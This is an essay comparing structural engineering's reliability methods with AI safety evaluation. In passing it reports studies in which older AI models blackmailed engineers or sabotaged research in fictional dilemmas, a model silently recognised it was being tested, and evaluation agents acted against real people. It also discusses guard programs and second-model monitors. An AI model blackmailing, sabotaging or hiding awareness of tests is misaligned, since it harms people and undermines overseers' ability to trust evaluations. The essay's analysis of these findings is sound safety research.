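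These statistics give a rough β for the office beam in Ohio. If its peak live load averages the full 65 pounds per square foot, the lighter of the two sections has a β of about 2.7. That is below 3.0 partly because the steel specification now sets φ at 0.9, rather than the 0.85 Galambos proposed. The heavier section, which the engineer chose only to reduce the sag, has a β of about 3.8. Limits on sagging often add strength beyond what the strength check requires.

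The American load standard adopted the new load factors in 1982. According to Ellingwood's history for NIST, they needed only minor changes over the next two decades.

### From fifty years to one

The 1980 targets refer to the highest load in 50 years. If the underlying quantities follow a bell curve, a β of 3.0 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.00135 over those 50 years, or 2.7 in 100,000 per year. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) gives the current load standard's target for ordinary buildings whose parts bend before they break as a β of 3.0, or a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 per year. That is about nine times the observed worldwide collapse rate, though a calculated failure is not necessarily a collapse.

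It also means one failure in roughly 30,000 years, which is too long to check by watching a roof. Maguire and colleagues illustrate the rate with the 10,000 or so communities in the United States, about one of which should see failures from too much snow every three years. The snow records behind this figure cover well under 150 years everywhere, and less than 50 in many places, so engineers have to fit a curve to the snow they have measured and extend it to heavier snow than any on record.

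More data has nevertheless improved the margins. The 1980 team based its snow factor of 1.6 on the average behaviour of eight locations, which gave some places too much margin and others too little. For the 2022 edition, researchers analysed nearly 8,000 measurement sites and replaced the common factor with loads calculated for each location. In Baltimore, the factored ground snow load rose from 40 pounds per square foot to 60. Snow there usually melts between storms, so the danger is a rare run of storms without a thaw. Minneapolis has snow every winter, and its worst winters are not so different from its normal ones. Baltimore County, Denver and Portland had already set higher loads of their own. Across the country, the factored load on a flat roof changed by only about 5 per cent on average.

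### What the calculation depended on

All of this requires a unit of strength. Galambos could divide R by Q because both were bending moments in kip-inches. If engineers had only been able to rank beams as stronger or weaker, they would have had no quantity to multiply by 1.6.

The calculation also depended on a theory that predicts a beam's strength from a few measurable properties. Tests of 41 beams came out close to its predictions, so engineers could apply the results to thousands of other beams with different spans and cross-sections. Forty-one would have been a tiny sample if each beam had behaved in its own way. The tests also showed how wrong the theory tends to be, so the margin could cover that error.

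Materials had to be consistent, so that the steel in the next building would resemble the steel in the tests. Inspection can help make them consistent. The brick wall in the survey has a β of 7.4 with inspected workmanship and 4.7 without, because uninspected walls are weaker on average and vary more.

Records of past loads are useful only if future loads will resemble them. Hintermaier and Lin, in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds* (2024), note that the wind maps in the current standard assume an unchanging climate. They simulated tropical cyclones under a scenario of high greenhouse gas emissions and found that the wind speed expected once in 50 years rises by about 10 per cent along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts during this century. In up to 54 per cent of coastal counties, a structure designed for the second-strictest of the standard's four risk categories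 would end up with no more protection than the standard intends for the lowest. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic, but there is little doubt about the direction of the change. *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate*, from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), reports that a chapter on future conditions is being prepared for the standard's 2028 edition.

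Finally, calibrating the margins required decades of accepted practice, which earlier codes had helped to create. Engineers worked for most of a century with safety factors without knowing the risk they carried, and Ellingwood's team later derived its reliability targets from the buildings that resulted. A first code therefore doesn't need calibrated margins, but it does need a unit of strength and a usable theory, because even the crude factor of 5/3 has to be applied to a calculated stress.

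### When a design leaves the range of the theory

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later. According to Cheruku (2018), engineers had designed it for winds of 120 miles per hour. The wind was blowing at 42 miles per hour on the morning it fell (Griggs, 2022). The pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, so the bridge was under roughly an eighth of the pressure it was designed to withstand.

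Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had relied on deflection theory, then a standard method for suspension bridges. In this theory, the weight of the hanging deck provides much of the stiffness needed to carry traffic, and deep trusses under the road appear to add little. An earlier design by the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff used solid girders only 8 feet deep, which made the bridge cheaper. The main span was 2,800 feet long, 72 times the width of the deck, which was an unprecedented ratio.

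The deck had risen and fallen in the wind since it was built. That morning it was moving in waves 38 times a minute when it suddenly began a slower twisting motion that tilted the road up to 45 degrees each way. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by the state's transportation department (WSDOT), describes the likely mechanism. A clamp on one of the main cables slipped, which allowed the deck to twist. The twisting changed the airflow around the girders, and the altered airflow pushed the deck further in the direction it was already moving. Each twist drew energy from the wind and made the next one larger. Experts still dispute parts of this sequence, but Griggs notes that they all agree the bridge's length, light weight, and narrow, shallow deck contributed to the failure.

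A margin against steady wind pressure could not protect the Tacoma Narrows Bridge from twisting. A load factor multiplies a load that the engineer can specify in advance, such as 50 pounds per square foot or a wind of 120 miles per hour. At Tacoma, the destructive forces came from the deck's own motion and grew with it. Moisseiff could have calculated a very high β for the bridge under a steady sideways push, and it would have been correct for that limit state, but he had no calculation for the twisting.

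Most other safeguards had worked as intended. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), the federal investigators' report, found the materials and workmanship to be of a high order and the supervision competent. Its conclusions, as reproduced by Griggs, were that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces usually considered, and that criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones. The report also found that the consultants' reputation entirely justified the funding agencies' trust in the design. WSDOT says that Moisseiff's design fully met the requirements of accepted theory. A second expert opinion would probably not have helped much, because the leading designers all shared the same assumptions.

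Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable against it. By the 1930s, however, designers attributed the old failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a history of such failures. He argued that the bridge's movements were not new and that engineers had forgotten the earlier cases.

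Engineers kept deflection theory and added aerodynamics to it. The replacement bridge of 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep, and the federal government now requires wind tunnel tests on a model of every bridge it helps pay for. By 1980, the National Bureau of Standards was listing wind flutter among the limit states that can bring a structure down.

In his history for NIST, Ellingwood writes that safety factors based on judgement work well as long as a technology is stable or changes slowly, because code writers then have time to learn from experience. Failures occur when engineers become overconfident or when construction gets ahead of what they know. Suspension bridges in the 1930s are a good example. He concludes that faster change calls for the probabilistic approach.

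That is only partly convincing. The approach forces engineers to state what they are uncertain about and how uncertain they are, which a factor of 5/3 never did. But its statistics come from tests and records of familiar structures, and its target comes from familiar practice. Ellingwood's own team declined to use models it considered developmental or speculative. A more careful estimate of V_R would not have supplied the guidance missing for structures of a new scale. Ammann, who investigated Moisseiff's bridge after working with him, wrote that such structures raise problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide".

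## Whether AI has a specification, a predictive theory or a margin

The engineer in Ohio could check the office beam because every term in the calculation had a value. AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions, are a good test of how many of those terms exist for AI. One example is an agent that changes bookings and issues refunds for an airline's customers. This is a favourable case because the job is narrow, the airline has written rules for it, and most people can recognise a wrong refund.

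### The beam calculation applied to an airline's agent

The calculation starts with a definition of failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models through simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test. They recorded a violation if an agent made an unauthorised change, got an amount of money wrong, skipped the identity check or let a customer persuade it to break the airline's policy. These violations resemble an engineer's limit states because a judge can check the transcript for each one separately. But even this narrow job was hard to specify. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The faulty tasks had made agents look more overconfident than they were, because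 an agent that was sure of a right answer lost marks whenever the key was wrong.

The load is harder to define. For a beam in bending, it can be reduced to one number, and a higher number is always worse, so the engineer can check the heaviest case and ignore the rest. Requests to an agent can't be ranked this way, even by difficulty. On GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty, some models behaved more consistently as the tasks got harder and others less consistently. How well models withstood disturbances had no systematic relation to difficulty. Most models coped with failed tools and rearranged data, but many did worse when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning.

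Strength has no real counterpart in an AI agent. Bending strength is a property of the beam, and an engineer can calculate it before anyone loads the floor, whereas an agent's success rate also depends on the requests it receives and changes when they change. Structural engineers calculate a probability of failure from strength and load, but developers measure an agent's probability of failure directly and have no underlying quantity they could increase to reduce it. The engineer in Ohio got more strength by moving from a 16-inch section to an 18-inch one, but a developer who wants half as many violations has to change the training and measure again.

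The available scores don't fill this gap. Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. These weights only rank violations by severity, since nobody has shown that exposing a customer's data is four times as bad as a small slip. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective choices. They also keep safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, agents commonly show this pattern, in which most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous.

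Agents are also less uniform than steel. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The formula measures only sameness, so an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Scores were modest for every model. Over 24 months of releases, up to mid-2026, overall reliability rose only slightly, much more slowly than accuracy. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

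The last requirement is a theory whose predictions someone has compared with tests, as Galambos did with 41 beams. For narrow failures, AI has something like this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the problem that developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and users then send billions. For each test query, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. This chance is often tiny but not zero, even for queries that the model nearly always refuses. They then examine how the highest chances grow as the number of queries increases, and find that they roughly follow

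−ln Q(n) = c ÷ nᵏ

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of the risk by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.7 and then 1.8, so one query in 100,000 should have at least about a 1 in 60 chance. A developer could estimate this from a test in which no query had produced the instructions. Engineers extrapolate from snow records in much the same way.

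Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts against much larger sets of queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they predicted the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the single riskiest query, the average error was about a factor of 50, and 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Galambos's beams had a scatter of 7 per cent. The AI forecasts are far cruder, but their error has been measured, so a developer could use it to set a margin. If forecasts are usually right to within a factor of ten, the developer can require a forecast ten or a hundred times below the risk it is willing to accept.

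*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 309 queries, each worded in 25 ways. Estimates from 30 per cent of them reliably forecast the worst risks in the rest.

Both methods assume that the queries in use resemble the queries in the test. The experiment by Jones and colleagues guaranteed this because one model wrote all 100,000 queries for a substance from the same instruction, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The forecasts also apply only to a model that already exists, whereas the engineer checked the beam before ordering the steel. Within those limits, a developer can specify a failure that people can name and recognise, and estimate its probability and the forecast's likely error, but most of what worries alignment researchers lies outside those limits.

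### Writing down what the system must do

The airline defined failure for its agent, but users ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim argues that calling such a model safe means nothing until someone has stated what would make it unsafe. Engineers verify a product against its requirements, so a product without requirements can neither pass nor fail. A metal rod passes or fails for a given load, duration and range of temperatures. At best, a safety audit of a model checks for many known kinds of failure, but without an agreed standard for the result or a statement of where people must not use the model.

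Readers objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Manheim accepted this and said that the argument concerned what people can claim to know. Others pointed out that some dangers need no standard, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed most life on Earth. Manheim accepted that too, as an informal but concrete way of being unsafe. The remaining claim is narrower than the title's but convincing: people can call a system safe only with respect to failures they have named. Structural engineers already check safety one limit state at a time, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a way its designers had not checked for.

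One reader thought construction had the easier task because its informal standard is "doesn't collapse", while a standard for AI would have to cover every type of harm. Manheim replied that building rules also cover matters such as radon and the size of fire exits. He is right, but all of these concern a building in a fixed place that people occupy in familiar ways. General-purpose models have no equally settled use from which to work out what a standard should cover.

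AI lacks a specification, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wants developers to write one. "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification," he posted on Twitter in 2022. He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use. A year earlier he had called it a very dumb mistake for people worried about extinction from AI to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields.

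Steven Byrnes quotes both posts in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and explains why he disagrees. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks people can.) Byrnes, a physicist who now works on alignment, spent several years at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

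According to Byrnes, engineers who need high reliability know exactly what the product must do and what conditions it will meet. They have models that predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of the parts. They design tests to produce measurements they can compare with those models, because a pass alone would not reveal what the models leave out. The solar instrument worked the first time, although nobody could test it inside the sun's atmosphere, because good theory let the engineers extrapolate from the conditions they could test.

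An AI that founds and runs companies would have no specification to start from. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI doing the same work would be valuable because it found actions nobody had thought of, so nobody could list the correct ones beforehand.

Byrnes thinks a long list of things the AI must not do, such as break the law, would not help either. A clever AI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long it is. If the AI follows the spirit, the list could be a single line telling it not to do bad things, but making an AI reliably obey that line is the same unsolved problem.

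In posing his dilemma, Byrnes underrates what a long document can do. One commenter on his post noted that AI companies already write very large specifications for how their models should respond to requests for weapons, medical advice and much else, and that these grow as the models become more capable. Experimental evidence also indicates that the wording matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The text therefore helps determine how a model interprets its later training, which a one-line instruction could hardly do in the same detail. But Achiam also wanted tolerances, and nobody can calculate from one of these documents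 how often a model will depart from it.

Another commenter defended narrower targets, such as making a single call to a model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track when people will drive it fast in cold rain. He accepts that language models can reach 99.99 per cent in a specific situation, but he objects that this doesn't address distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. A car's reliability on the track is weak evidence of its reliability in the rain, and engineers could extrapolate from one to the other only if they understood the car deeply.

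Both are right, but about different systems. The airline can keep its agent close to the track by limiting what it may do, much as Ohio's building owners post a floor's design load. A narrow target is useful for such an agent, but less so as developers give agents more open-ended work, and Byrnes expects enormous economic pressure to do that. He still calls engineering discipline the bare minimum for getting a system right the first time in a new situation, but says that nobody yet knows how to apply it to AGI. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives or disposition, and that its actions would follow from those.

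### What current theory can predict

Scaling laws are the most successful predictive theory of language models. They are formulas that relate a model's size and the amount of data and computing power used to train it to its average error in predicting the next fragment of text. Developers fit them to small training runs and use them to plan large ones. Like Galambos's theory for beams, they predict a measurable property of something that does not exist yet.

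The property, however, is an error averaged over an enormous amount of text, so it barely changes if a model behaves badly in one rare situation. An engineer would likewise learn little about one bad weld from the average strength of a year's steel. The specific abilities that come with a lower average error are also hard to predict. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, write that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

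A theory that predicted a model's performance from its parts would have to come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break models down into understandable components and describe how these combine to produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved away from that goal and now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier pivot by Google DeepMind's team, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

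One reason is urgency. Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The other is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

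Newer tools can still reveal a good deal about a model's internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe in words the internal numbers of a language model at a given moment, and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

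This is closer to an inspector's crack detector than to the theory of bending. It can reveal what a model is doing in a situation that has already come up, but it doesn't predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried, the kind of prediction Byrnes's engineers needed for the sun. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

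Without a theory, developers have to find out by experiment whether alignment training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from blackmailing engineers or sabotaging research, which they sometimes did in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers in the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

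Training these models on cases very close to the test improved their results on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* compares the general problem to hidden failures in an oil refinery. A driver notices at once when a tyre goes flat on the road, but a flat spare goes unnoticed until someone needs it. Training a model to pass tests for deception can similarly turn a visible fault into a hidden one.

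Kutasov and colleagues got better results with conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations brought the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much material, although the model in them faced no dilemma itself and took no actions. They also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

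So alignment training can generalise, and teaching reasons seems to work better than teaching actions alone. But several of the results surprised the researchers, which suggests that they had no theory to predict them. The field has useful recipes, as builders did before anyone could calculate a beam. The results also depended heavily on details. When the researchers left out one step, in which a model rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. Lindsey, writing seven months later, still says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

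### Safety cases, for systems without a rulebook

Some industries have to approve systems that no detailed code covers. They usually use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a research programme on them.

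A common format has three layers. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice carry out a cyberattack". The evidence might be a set of test results. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, for instance because the tests cover every step such an attack requires. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without an argument.

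When Ohio's building officials judge a design that the code does not cover, they can still use the code as a benchmark. AI developers have no code to compare their systems with. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue instead that a model is no worse than the people or software already doing the job, although nobody formally certified those either.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who both have long experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls, divide the work of a serious safety case into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must achieve in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with all the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the specification, and assemble the whole safety argument.

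Nearly every step in this sequence is difficult for AI. Learned systems are hard to specify and verify because nobody understands well enough how they work. The developer of a general-purpose model also doesn't know the environment it will be used in, and so cannot properly look for hazards there. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that America's aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because software is safe or dangerous only as part of a particular aircraft. On that reasoning, an authority could approve an airline's AI booking agent but not the model inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers study a range of representative applications in detail, which seems a sensible compromise.

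Their account of aviation also shows that better theory would not be enough. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The faults lay in the requirements or in an earlier stage of development, as in the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. An AI developer with a perfect theory of neural networks could still leave a danger out of the safety requirements.

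Bloomfield and Rushby set a high standard for the argument in a safety case. Whoever writes it must record every doubt they can think of, then either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They must also ask how much each piece of evidence adds, and whether it would support the opposite conclusion equally well. If a week of attempts to make a model misbehave finds nothing, the model may be safe, the attackers may have lacked skill, or the model may have noticed the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. A safety case would have to rule out the last two explanations.

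A safety case would also have to put numbers on how rarely the system fails dangerously and how confident its assessors are in that figure. For the most critical systems, the failure rate is around one in a billion per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the usual tests of AI models provide "very low confidence", and that the field lacks theories connecting what testers measure to what users need to know. If a regulator ordered developers to write safety cases, it would probably get better lists of hazards and better records, but the order would not produce the missing theories.

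One way around the gap is to add a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked program that monitors the complicated one and blocks dangerous actions. The airline could use a few lines of ordinary software to reject any refund larger than the fare. This works because checking a refund is much easier than handling a customer. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for an AI that runs a company.

Developers can also have a second model check the first. If each misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a million. If they both miss the same actions, they still miss one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers can't simply assume that such failures are independent, and the assumption is especially doubtful for two models with similar training.

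Feakins and colleagues make a different complaint, that most safety cases for AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In the established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing and maintain it until the system retires. The safety case for an aeroplane covers the choices engineers made throughout its design, and test results are only one part of it. A safety case for AI would similarly have to cover the choice of training data and methods. This is good advice, and developers could follow it now, but it relies on knowing which choices in training make a model safer. Kutasov and colleagues have begun to supply that knowledge for one kind of misbehaviour.

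### Putting numbers on the risk

Other industries express the risk that remains after all precautions as a number. In the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer tries to place AI on the same scale. The author shares MIRI's aim of preventing the building of AI smarter than people, but the views in the review are the author's own.

Refineries sort risks by likelihood and severity. The highest risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person, about the average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a space mission. For human extinction caused by AI, the engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question's wording.

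The comparison is looser than it looks, as the engineer partly admits. The survey figure covers a whole field over an unspecified period, while the refinery figure covers one hazard in one year, and neither accounts for benefits. More fundamentally, the survey figure is expert opinion. A β of 3.0 is also only notional, but Ellingwood's team could calculate how far changing a load factor moved it, whereas nobody can calculate how far changing a training method would reduce the 5 per cent. The survey figure also shifts with the wording of the question, so it cannot be the basis for a margin.

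AI lacks the kind of predictive theory that physicists had during the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million. He could set such a limit because physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate whether they would spread. Byrnes uses this example to point out that testing could not have replaced that calculation, because setting off a series of slightly larger bombs would not prevent the one that ignites the air.

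For AI, the engineer can only roughly guess how much each measure would reduce the risk. An international ban on superintelligence might cut it by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10. Together they would at best reduce a 5 per cent risk to about 50 in a million, which is well above Compton's limit.

AI also has no obvious target. Ellingwood's team took theirs from buildings that the profession already considered satisfactory, but there is no comparable stock of trusted, highly autonomous AI systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question, and note that people accept some ways of dying far more readily than others. They cite one judgement that the tolerable risk of death from self-driving cars is a hundredth of the tolerable risk from human drivers.

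As of December 2025, the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. No one can currently give a credible figure for the risk of extinction. But for the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied, a company could publish a forecast for each named behaviour, with the number of queries it covers and the record of past errors. Outsiders could then check the forecast against what happened.

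## Load tests on structures and evaluations of AI models

AI developers can't calculate how a model will behave in new conditions, so they depend on evaluations. Structural engineers also test when they can't trust a calculation. They apply a proof load, a known load above the normal service load, to the finished structure and check that it holds.

Load testing was once an ordinary step in opening a bridge. The Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019) lists three bridges, in Serbia, Switzerland and France, that collapsed during load tests. Testing became less important as calculation improved in the twentieth century, although France, Italy and Switzerland still require a load test before a new bridge opens.

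Elsewhere, engineers usually test a structure because they have a particular doubt about it. ACI's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions new types of construction, concrete samples weaker than intended, and new uses that bring heavier loads. ACI's *Load Testing of Concrete Structures* (2023), the institute's code for these tests, adds structures whose dimensions and materials are impractical to measure.

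### Loading a concrete floor

The American concrete standard, ACI 318, has always included a load test. Take an office floor that weighs 80 pounds per square foot, with another 10 for the ceiling and ducts, and the same live load of 65 as the floor in Ohio. (The weights are again invented.) Kesner, Larosche and Ziehl, in *Load Testing*, give the rule that the standard adopted in 2019. For a floor like this one, the test load is its own weight, plus 1.1 times the other permanent load, plus 1.6 times the live load:

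80 + 1.1 × 10 + 1.6 × 65 = 195 pounds per square foot

That is 92 per cent of the factored load of 212 pounds per square foot that an engineer would design the floor for. The floor already carries its own weight, so if the ceiling isn't up yet, the crew has to add 115 pounds per square foot, or about 22 inches of water. Engineers do use water. *Load Testing of Concrete Structures* (Tumialan, Galati and Nanni, 2014) describes a deteriorated football stadium from the 1930s where engineers stacked plastic drums on the seating and gradually filled them through water meters.

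The crew adds the load in stages and measures the sag after each one. They leave the full load in place for 24 hours, measure again, remove the load, and take a last measurement a day later. The floor must show no serious damage. A floor that stays bent has probably suffered damage inside, so it must also recover at least three quarters of its greatest sag, unless that sag was tiny.

Until 2019, a floor could also pass by sagging no more than its span squared divided by 20,000 times its depth. For a floor 20 inches deep that spans 30 feet, this is about a third of an inch. Kesner and colleagues trace the limit to its original version, from 1936, which had 12,000 in place of 20,000. That pass mark was itself calculated from beam theory, as the sag predicted for concrete under 40 per cent of the stress that would crush it.

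Measuring the sag also gives engineers some warning. ACI 318 now allows a faster method in which hydraulic jacks load and unload the floor repeatedly, pushing harder as the test goes on. If the sag starts to grow faster than the load, damage has begun and the engineers can stop. Bridge testers do the same with trucks. The Transportation Research Board recommends starting with a weight that the bridge regularly carries, then increasing it to the target in at least three steps and checking the sensors after every crossing. The basic target is 1.4 times the effect of the truck that the owner wants to allow, including an allowance for bouncing. The target is higher for a bridge that is in poor condition or could collapse if a single part failed.

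Some materials don't give this warning. High-strength concrete may respond almost in proportion to the load until shortly before it breaks, so ACI leaves it out of its testing code unless the engineer in charge decides otherwise.

### What surviving the load rules out

A proof load sets a lower limit on a structure's strength. BSCES's *Load Testing of Existing Concrete Structures* points out that a proof load doesn't determine the ultimate strength.

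Suppose the strengths of a certain kind of beam follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 13. About 6 per cent of the beams are too weak to hold a load of 80, which is 1.54 standard deviations below the average. A beam that holds 80 isn't one of them, but its strength could still be 81 or 120.

Nearly all the danger comes from the 6 per cent of beams that the test excludes. Suppose the highest load in service averages 50, with a standard deviation of 9. Under the Transportation Research Board's formulas, an untested beam has a probability of failure of about 8 in 10,000, or a β of 3.2. For a beam that has held 80, the probability is about 1.3 in 100,000, which is 60 times lower, and β is 4.2. A gentler test, with a load of 60, would exclude only one beam in a thousand and lower the probability of failure by about a third.

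However, 6 per cent of these beams would fail during the harder test, so engineers have to weigh what they would learn from a higher load against the chance of wrecking the structure. Evaluations of AI agents can also do damage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in 2026 after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this incident as one of several across the field.

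### From twenty beams to 1,400

Engineers never test most structures at their full design load, and when they do test one, they usually test only a few parts. Tumialan and colleagues describe a parking garage in which engineers strengthened 1,400 cracked concrete beams by bonding carbon fibre to them. The method was new at the time, so they tested 20 representative beams. The tests showed that the strengthened beams could carry their design loads.

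By counting alone, 20 successes prove little. If a share p of all the beams is too weak, the chance that n randomly chosen beams all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5 per cent when np reaches about 3. After n clean trials, then, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

For 20 beams the limit is about 15 per cent, so some 200 of the 1,400 could still have been too weak.

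The engineers had better grounds for confidence than this. An analysis had already shown how much strength the beams lacked, and the 20 tests checked whether the carbon fibre supplied it. If it did in those 20, mechanics gives no reason to expect a different result in similar beams with the same repair. Engineers testing part of another old stadium took a similar approach. They pushed two neighbouring sections apart with jacks, corrected their mathematical model to fit the measured movement, and used it to check sections they had not tested.

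Testers can also choose a specimen whose result is easier to extend to untested ones. eCFR's *Structural load tests*, the American federal rule for manufactured homes, requires a proof-tested assembly to hold 1.75 times its live load for 12 hours and to have the lowest quality of materials and workmanship in production. If the worst assembly holds, the better ones should too. Alternatively, the manufacturer can test at least three assemblies of average quality at 2.5 times the live load. Both options depend on knowing what makes one assembly weaker than another.

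An AI developer rarely knows that about requests to a model, so the developer must mostly rely on counting failures in trials. Showing a failure rate below 3 in 100,000, the annual figure behind the American load standard, takes about 100,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7 in 100,000.

A developer can afford to run 100,000 trials of an AI model, but the building standard's limit of 3 in 100,000 is the probability of failure over a whole year of use, not in a single trial. An AI model that failed in 3 of every 100,000 requests and handled a million requests a year would fail about 30 times a year. To keep the chance of any failure in that year to 3 in 100,000, the developer would need evidence from about 100 billion trials without a failure.

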